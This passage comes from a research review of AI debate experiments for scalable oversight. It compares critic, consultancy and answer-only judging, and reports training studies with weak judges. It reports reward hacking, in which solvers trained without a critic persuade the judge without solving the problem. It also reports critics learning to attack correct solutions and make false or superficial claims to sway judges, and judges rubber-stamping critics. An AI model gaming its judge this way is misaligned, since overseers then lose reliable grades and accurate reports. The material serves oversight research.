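- Gemini 3 Flash improved in both respects. Its wrong acceptances fell from 13.3% to 8.3%, and its wrong rejections from 10.8% to none.
- Opus 4.5 wrongly rejected 21.0% of all solutions without a debate and 0.8% with one, but its wrong acceptances rose slightly, from 16.0% to 18.5%.

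For Opus, then, the whole gain came from recognising right solutions. Even after a debate, the judge accepted nearly half of the wrong ones.

### When a critic is worth having

Elasky and colleagues propose that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the answer-only judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them.

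They considered a simpler explanation, that models are better at checking solutions than at producing them. The strong model was better at checking in all five pairs, so this cannot explain why only three benefited. The critic's lead over the answer-only judge predicts the results much better. Below, the lead is calculated from the critics' verdicts, and the gain is the judge's improvement from reading the critic's opening statement, both in points of macro-F1.

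| Strong model and judge | Critic's lead over the answer-only judge | Judge's gain from the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 18 | 18 |
| Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 12 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 19 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B | −6 | −2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 1 | 2 |

A judge who copied the critic's verdict would gain exactly the critic's lead, so the close match in the table is what we would expect if judges mostly deferred to the critic, whether or not they checked anything.

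To find out how judges reached their verdicts, the researchers had Claude Opus review the transcripts. In the three successful pairs, judges did their own checking in 78–100% of correct verdicts, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of correct verdicts without a critic but only 16–31% with one. For the smaller Qwen judge, the share fell from 61–67% without a critic to 25–53% with one.

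In one of the code problems, the judge successfully checked the critic's objection. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The strong model's program attempted any s from n upwards, although the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. The answer-only judge retraced the sample inputs and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the lower bound. The judge rederived it and tried n = 3 and s = 3, a case that neither model had run. The smallest possible sum for n = 3 is 5, so the judge rejected the program.

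In a gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was 0. The program printed 4 instead of 1. The judge wrote a table of checks that wrongly said the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

These cases show that checking can matter, but there is only weak evidence that it explains why some pairs succeeded and others didn't. In the two pairs where judges checked less, the critic also had little or nothing to add, so either factor could explain the results. No human verified the ratings. The gpt-oss judge was also about as accurate with a debate as without one, even though it did far less checking.

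The team's June 2026 update to the forum post suggests that judges defer to the critic. Qwen3.5-35B had appeared to check nearly everything, but its recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of the drop is probably because critics make mistakes on harder problems, but the team still concludes that judges are probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's view.

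The critic's own mistakes therefore matter. As critic, Opus 4.6 endorsed about half of the wrong solutions that another copy of it had written. Critics usually failed by accepting a solution's approach and checking only whether it was carried out correctly. On code, they also invented faults, sometimes by tracing a correct program incorrectly. The smaller Qwen critic objected to 16% of correct solutions. On the puzzles, where several worked examples can expose a false objection, critics objected to fewer than 3% of correct solutions.

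### A better judge or a better prompt

The benefit of a critic also depends on how well the judge does without one. Elasky and colleagues repeated the judging for the larger Qwen pair with simpler instructions, and then with the 122B model as both judge and debater.

Simpler instructions raised the answer-only score from 0.661 to 0.746, nearly half of what the critic's opening statement had added. The stronger judge's answer-only score was 0.801 with the original instructions. Scores with a critique stayed at about 0.85, so the gain from reading it shrank from 18.5 points to 10.1 with the simpler instructions and 4.6 with the stronger judge. The 4.6-point gain is still statistically significant, with a 95% range of 1.9 to 7.4 points. Improving the instructions takes almost no effort, whereas a stronger judge may not exist in real oversight.

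The original instructions told the judge to distrust the strong model's defence and construct its own test. This probably didn't make the judge reject too many right solutions, although Elasky and colleagues suspect it did. In their error counts, the answer-only judge wrongly rejected only 4.7% of solutions, and correcting all of those mistakes would have raised its score only to about 0.71. The instructions also told the judge to demand a concrete failing input before marking a solution wrong and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt, which may have done more harm by making wrong solutions too easy to accept.

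Simpler instructions, however, lowered the gpt-oss judge's score in every format, partly because the judge more often failed to give its verdict in a readable form.

### One critique instead of a debate

In the successful pairs, judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening statement did as well as judges who read the full debate. Their verdicts agreed on 94% to 99% of problems. For the smaller Qwen judge, the later speeches changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, but did not improve macro-F1.

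The shorter format is also cheaper. Once the strong model had written its solution, a full debate between Gemini models cost about $0.49 per puzzle, a single critique $0.13 and an answer-only verdict $0.06. For the Opus pair, the costs were $1.55, $0.76 and $0.43.

Extra computation alone does not explain the critic's value, which comes from examining the solution. In a preliminary test on code, the researchers gave the judge two consultants, each defending its own solution. Compared with one consultant, this made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's score by 5.6 points.

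Rebuttals may still be useful when debate is used to train or select models. Arcadia Alignment found that a rebuttal round improved the selection of solutions on two kinds of task but worsened it on a third.

### The studies before and after

Three months before the May paper, Elasky and Nakasako had reported mostly negative results. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B, on Python programming tasks and an earlier set of ARC-AGI puzzles. In some formats a critic discussed one solution, and in others two models each defended its own solution. The judge could mark both solutions as right or both as wrong.

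Debate was less accurate than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and won in one. The single win came on the puzzles, when the researchers selected the best of four drafts for each speech. The answer-only judge matched or beat both formats in nearly every condition, so adding speeches to the solutions rarely improved accuracy.

The worst result came from GPT-5 models on the programming tasks with two solutions. The judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions without speeches, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. Debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge had given without speeches, and 76% of those changes were for the worse, so accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when two models argue confidently, the judge assumes that at least one must be right.

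In the May paper, the team instead blames the programming benchmark. They reviewed its 1,140 tasks and flagged problems in 57%, including tests that rejected valid programs. A judge who accepts a valid program that such a test rejects appears to have made a mistake. This could account for part of the 90%, but not for the results on the puzzles, where debate also failed to beat the answer-only judge. The May experiments used stronger models, different problems and only one solution at a time, any of which could have contributed to the better results.

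The June update adds olympiad mathematics. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Strong model and judge | Answer only | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

All three judges did worse with consultancy than when they read the solution alone. The gpt-oss judge did 6 points better with debate than with consultancy, which the team counts as a success for debate, but it did just as well with no speeches as with debate. Across code, logic and mathematics, the team finds that debate beats consultancy in five of eight cases, but debate beats the answer-only judge by more than 1 point in only four.

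Debate's lead over consultancy for the larger Qwen pair also depends heavily on the measure. It is 15.5 points in macro-F1, 6.3 in balanced accuracy and 2.5 in plain accuracy.

The team described another drawback of mathematics in the first version of the post. Models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps. Since only the final answer counted, a critic could push the judge towards the wrong verdict by pointing out a real flaw in the reasoning.

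The update puts more weight on the explanation that a judge needs a minimum level of ability, below which it summarises arguments instead of checking them and makes elementary errors when it does check. This fits Qwen3-4B, which did not benefit from debate in code or mathematics. It fits gpt-oss-20B less well, because that judge had the highest answer-only score of the five judges in the May study and its critic was worse at the task than it was. A judge can therefore gain nothing from a critique either because it is too weak to use it or because it already judges well enough alone.

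### Assisted grading or debate

The researcher who questioned macro-F1 also had a more basic objection to the experiments. Because the critic is free to agree, the researcher considered the setup "a scaffolded grader", a judge with some extra help, and not adversarial debate. The researcher argued that oversight research needs to test what happens when a model is trying to win.

The team accepted that their format is collaborative. They had let the critic choose its position to make the comparison with open consultancy as fair as possible. For future training, they described a reward scheme that would create some conflict. If the two models disagree, one gains and the other loses. If they agree, both lose when they are wrong and get nothing when they are right. The team also plans to test fully zero-sum debates.

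The objection limits what the results show about the original debate proposal, because neither model here had a reason to lie. A judge who mostly follows the critic does well when the critic is competent and sincere, but an incompetent or insincere critic could easily mislead that judge. The results are still relevant to developers deciding whether to show a grader a second model's opinion, though the right choice depends on the models.

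Five pairs are too few to establish a rule about when a critic's opinion helps. Elasky and colleagues present their condition as a hypothesis and recommend testing it on a small set of solutions with known grades before relying on a critic. All their pairs came from one model family, so critic and judge may overlook the same mistakes. When another commenter raised this, the team agreed it was likely and said they would test critics and judges from different families.

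## The same baselines when debate is used for training

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but most of the experiments so far tested fixed models. Some researchers therefore think these experiments test the wrong thing, because the value of a critic may only appear once a model has learned what the judge will accept.

### Why fixed models may be a poor guide

Suppose a judge always overlooks one kind of mistake, which a model makes in 1% of its answers. In a test on a fixed model, a critic that points out this mistake can raise the judge's accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. In training, though, the judge rewards the mistake every time, so the model may learn to make it much more often. The same critic could prevent most of that increase, even though it barely improved the judge's accuracy in the test.

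Fixed models may also not debate the way the theory assumes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in their 2024 study that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only when debaters have finished learning to win against the judge. They used fixed models as a proxy, which they thought was sensible to try before training. In their 2026 training study, the critic often conceded at first but rarely did later. Training may therefore remove the concessions that made some earlier debates easier to judge.

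Training could also remove a benefit seen with fixed models if the debaters learn to exploit the judge. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, point out that an ordinary test of judge accuracy measures the judge only at the start of training, so it can't be used to predict whether the judge will become more or less reliable as training continues.

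### What the baselines become

Training also changes which accuracy matters most. When people use the trained model, Kenton and colleagues (2026) keep only its first answer and discard the critic and the rest of the debate. The strong model's direct answer, a baseline in earlier sections, is now the result. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the models still debate after training, though without human feedback, so the quality of the debate still matters.

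| Comparison with fixed models | Equivalent in training |
|---|---|
| Judge marks an answer with no critic | Model trained on those marks (the floor) |
| Judge marks an answer after a debate | Model trained on those marks |
| Judge has the full information | Model trained on the true answers (the ceiling) |

The floor resembles the answer-only judge of Elasky and colleagues, except that the judge's grades are now used to train the model. The ceiling is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). It works only on problems with an answer key, and developers wouldn't need a judge for those.

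The judge's own answers are a further baseline. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues treat the judge-alone condition as a form of supervised learning, in which a model is rewarded for agreeing with what the judge already believes. They treat the condition in which the judge reads one argument as a simplified version of RLHF. In their experiment, the two conditions gave models almost the same incentive to be honest, so the argument added nothing useful to the training signal.

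### An early experiment with a trained judge

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained versions of the AI company Anthropic's Claude 2 to debate QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's. The debater that the judge favoured received a reward, and the other received an equal penalty. The judge also learned from the correct answers to 1,586 training questions, as did a "blind" judge who saw no arguments. These are their scores on 500 other questions:

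| Judge's training step | With debate | Judge alone | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

Training both judges on the same questions makes this a fair comparison. The judge alone did not improve, so the judge with debates probably got better at using them rather than at guessing. Measuring from 50% would have made the final uplift look like nearly 28 points.

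However, the results provide little evidence about the effect of training the debaters. Each score for the judge with debate is an average over debaters from different stages of training, so the rise in scores reflects changes in the judge. Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues later reported a gain from training debaters, but they did not report a judge-alone score.

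### Mathematics with a frozen judge

The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues measured how training with debate affects a model. The model was in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The researchers kept the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, frozen, so it did not learn during the experiment.

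One model played both solver and critic, with different instructions for each role. The solver wrote a solution, the critic commented on it, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. If the judge voted for the solution six times out of eight, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

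The critic therefore gained whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. It was instructed by default to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them. This incentive makes the experiment more adversarial than that of Elasky and colleagues, whose critic had no incentive to mislead.

In the baseline, the judge voted on the solution without a critique. Only the ceiling condition used the true answers in training. The scores below are for problems that the model did not train on:

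| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge solves the problems itself | 66.7% |
| Model trained without a critic, at its peak | 72.6% |
| Model trained with debate, at its peak | 74.7% |
| Model trained on true answers, at its peak | 77.3% |

With one more decimal place, the performance gap recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

This is the formula Khan and colleagues used, but the floor here is the best result of training without a critic instead of an unaided judge's accuracy. All three scores belong to the model in training. The 45% is therefore the extra benefit of adding a critic to training that already works to some extent, and it isn't comparable with the roughly 60% that Khan and colleagues found.

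If the baseline were the judge's own accuracy of 66.7%, debate training would recover 8.04 of 10.60 percentage points, or 76%, and training without a critic would recover 56%. Both trained models solve more problems than their judge, so beating the judge is not evidence for debate. Even the judge's unaided grades were good enough to bring out much of the model's greater ability.

The 45% is also less precise than it looks, because Kenton and colleagues had only one run for the ceiling, while they pooled four debate runs and three runs without a critic. If the ceiling were 75.85%, the bottom of its 95% range, the share recovered would rise to 66%, and a ceiling equally far above the estimate would lower it to about 34%.

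The paper calculates a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warns that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate's 2-point lead is encouraging but small.

### What happens after the peak

Without a critic, the model's accuracy rose and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The model had learned to earn reward by persuading the judge without solving the problem, which is a form of reward hacking. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak.

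To measure how well the judge distinguished right solutions from wrong ones, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (ab − cd) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d))

Here a is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, b the number of wrong ones it rejects, c the number of wrong ones it accepts, and d the number of right ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the solutions are right scores 0.

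An invented example shows how reward can rise as the judge gets worse. Of 100 solutions, 70 are right. At first the judge accepts 65 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.63. Later it accepts 69 right ones and 25 wrong ones. The share of solutions accepted has risen from 75% to 94%, but the judge's MCC has fallen to 0.29. Someone who saw only the rewards would think the model had improved.

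In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. Without a critic, the judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The later decline matters more than the difference between the peaks because developers need the true answers to find the peak. Without an answer key, they would see the reward rising and might train well past the best point. Comparing the peak scores assumes that developers know when to stop. If they train too long, debate's advantage will be larger than 2 points. Kenton and colleagues chart the decline but don't give a final accuracy.

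Developers could reduce this problem by having experts check a small sample of answers during training and stopping when accuracy falls. Debate would then have less of an advantage. But such checks may be impractical for the tasks that most need better supervision, such as open-ended research.

Slower training may explain part of debate's stability. The researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only half of each batch of examples trained the solver. Both could delay reward hacking even if the critic contributed nothing. A run without a critic at the same pace would test this. Accuracy levelled off after about 40% of the training steps and then held, which is some evidence against this explanation, since the model had ample time to get worse.

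The researchers also tried to make the baseline harder to exploit. In one version the judge compared two solutions, and in another the solver wrote short numbered steps. Neither did as well as the original baseline, so debate was compared with the strongest of the three.

### When the judge is weaker

Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weakened judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. Debate again protected the judge better than training without a critic. Letting the solver reply to the critique helped further, although it had given no advantage with the normal judge. With the reply, the model became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a single critique.

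This differs from the fixed-model tests, where extra rounds rarely helped and the weakest judges often gained nothing. However, the judge in this experiment had less room to reason, which is different from knowing less or being unable to follow an argument. The critic also made false claims that easily influenced the judge, so the better result did not come from an honest exchange.

In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver became about as accurate as usual, with or without a critic. They consider this a mild test because a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one that is following a prompt.

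### Why the critic needs a word limit

Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critiques. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was too easily impressed by length. Kenton and colleagues also report that the solver's accuracy collapsed.

They tested limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew with each extra word. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Training went similarly under all three limits, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. Nobody knows whether a somewhat higher limit would also work, or whether other judges would need a lower one.

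The 150-word limit may keep the critic from fully explaining a subtle error in a long proof, and the judge may miss the error if the critic has to leave out a step. Irving and colleagues expected a critic to help by leading the judge to the decisive flaw, but this critic had to say less so that it would not mislead the judge.

Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible, whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, because users see only the solver's first answer. But they consider it a serious weakness that some of the critic's tactics were superficial attempts to influence the judge.

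A separate experiment suggests that the critic had more information than it conveyed. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the researchers trained it on the true answers, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too erratic to learn from or too hard to change.

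Carro and colleagues consider preventing judge exploitation an open problem, and doubt that weak AI judges are reliable enough for fully automated training. They base this doubt on fixed models, several of which became less accurate after reading debates. The mathematics result shows that a weak judge can still support useful training, but only with restrictions that the researchers found by trial and error.

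### A better solver and a worse judge

Wells and colleagues also trained a solver and a critic on competition mathematics. Both were versions of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the shorter debate, the critic replied once to the solution. In the longer one, the solver then answered the critique and the critic replied once more.

With both kinds of debate, the solver's final accuracy was between that of a model trained without a critic and that of one trained on the true answers. Unlike in the study by Kenton and colleagues, accuracy rose throughout training in every condition, including the one without a critic. When Qwen3-30B was also the judge, the conditions gave similar results, probably because this judge could mark solutions almost perfectly from the start.

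In the longer debate, however, the Llama judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to attack solutions harshly whether or not they were wrong, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, which let the critic speak last and always rewarded it for a rejection. *When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou, also describes incentives going wrong in a related game, despite rewards designed to follow the theory.

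The solver could improve while the judge got worse because the judge was still more likely to accept a right solution than a wrong one. Suppose the judge first accepts 80% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones, and later accepts only 30% and 2%. If 70% of solutions are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 80% to about 50%, but right solutions still get a higher average reward. Wells and colleagues had the solver attempt each problem eight times and compared each reward with the average of the eight. If the critic lowered all eight rewards equally, the differences from the average would stay the same.

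This training would have looked like a failure on a test of the judge's accuracy, even though the solver had improved. That test result would still be a good reason to worry about using the trained critic to check answers later.

The evidence for that improvement is preliminary. It comes from one run per condition, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts. They also had no condition with an untrained critic, so they couldn't tell whether training the critic helped. Kenton and colleagues add that these problems were too easy for the models, and think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted the length of the models' reasoning.

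### Choosing the best of many answers

Training is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, used a cheaper substitute called best-of-N selection. Its researchers generated many solutions to each problem and selected the ones the judge rated highest. This favours the same answers that training would reward, without changing the model.

They used 28 problems in programming, ARC-AGI puzzles and formal proofs. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge estimated the probability that each solution was right. If r is a solution's rank among the N solutions, with the highest-rated ranked N, its chance of winning a best-of-n selection is

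(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, a random choice picks the judge's favourite 2% of the time. Best-of-10 picks it 18% of the time, so the judge's preferences, including any mistaken ones, have much more influence.

On the programming problems, stronger selection without a critic raised the judge's approval but lowered the accuracy of the chosen solutions. Adding a critic prevented this drop in accuracy. On the puzzles, selection without a critic raised accuracy by about 20 points, so even a weak judge's scores can be useful without a critic's help.

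The researchers also gave the solver extra room to reason, equivalent to the longest critique and reply. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but extra reasoning did better on formal proofs. Without this allowance in the baseline, readers could therefore mistake the effect of additional computation for a benefit of debate.

Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference to accuracy. A follow-up analysis in the comments found that averaging the judge's ratings over several ordinary critiques helped much more than looking for the harshest one. These results suggest that much of the benefit comes from having a critic at all, rather than from making the critic better at winning.

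Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion. In their preliminary experiments, training against a frozen critic did no better than training without one, so they consider it essential to train the critic too. The difference may come from the method, because a solver in best-of-N selection can't learn a trick on one problem and use it on the next, as it can in training. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation, which may be important because Kenton and colleagues found that skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. A fixed critic might be good enough for selecting among existing answers but fail once a solver has learned how to defeat it.
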